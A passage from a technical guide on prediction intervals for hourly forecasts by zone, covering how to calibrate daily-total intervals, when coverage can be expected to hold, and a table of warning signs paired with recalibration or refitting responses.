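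Daily totals also need their own interval. Adding up the 24 lower ends and the 24 upper ends gives a range about 4.9 times too wide if the hourly errors are independent and equally large. The operator should sum the hourly forecasts and calibrate the daily interval on the residuals of past daily totals.

### Conditions and warning signs

The intervals can be expected to cover at close to the stated rate, and evenly, when:

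- the forecaster, its preprocessing and the sources of its inputs are the same as when the operator recorded the residuals;
- the fitting and calibration data played no part in training the forecaster, and their inputs are the ones available when each forecast would have been issued;
- the features contain information about the size of the errors, which the last layer alone may not provide in usable form, as Jordahn and colleagues found;
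- the calibration period is long compared with the runs of misses and includes the conditions that occur in use;
- new inputs resemble the fitting set;
- the user needs one hour of one zone at a time.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Coverage is off by a similar amount in all groups, or the offsets keep moving in one direction | Recalibrate on recent data and reset the offsets |
| One zone or horizon stays well below the others | Calibrate it separately, then refit if that fails |
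| A classifier can predict the misses | Add the inputs it relies on, and refit |
| Widths have a higher pinball loss than hour-by-hour widths | Check for a changed forecaster, and refit |
| The share of unfamiliar inputs rises and stays high | Refit with recent data |
| The stored inputs give different forecasts or features | Collect new residuals, refit and recalibrate |
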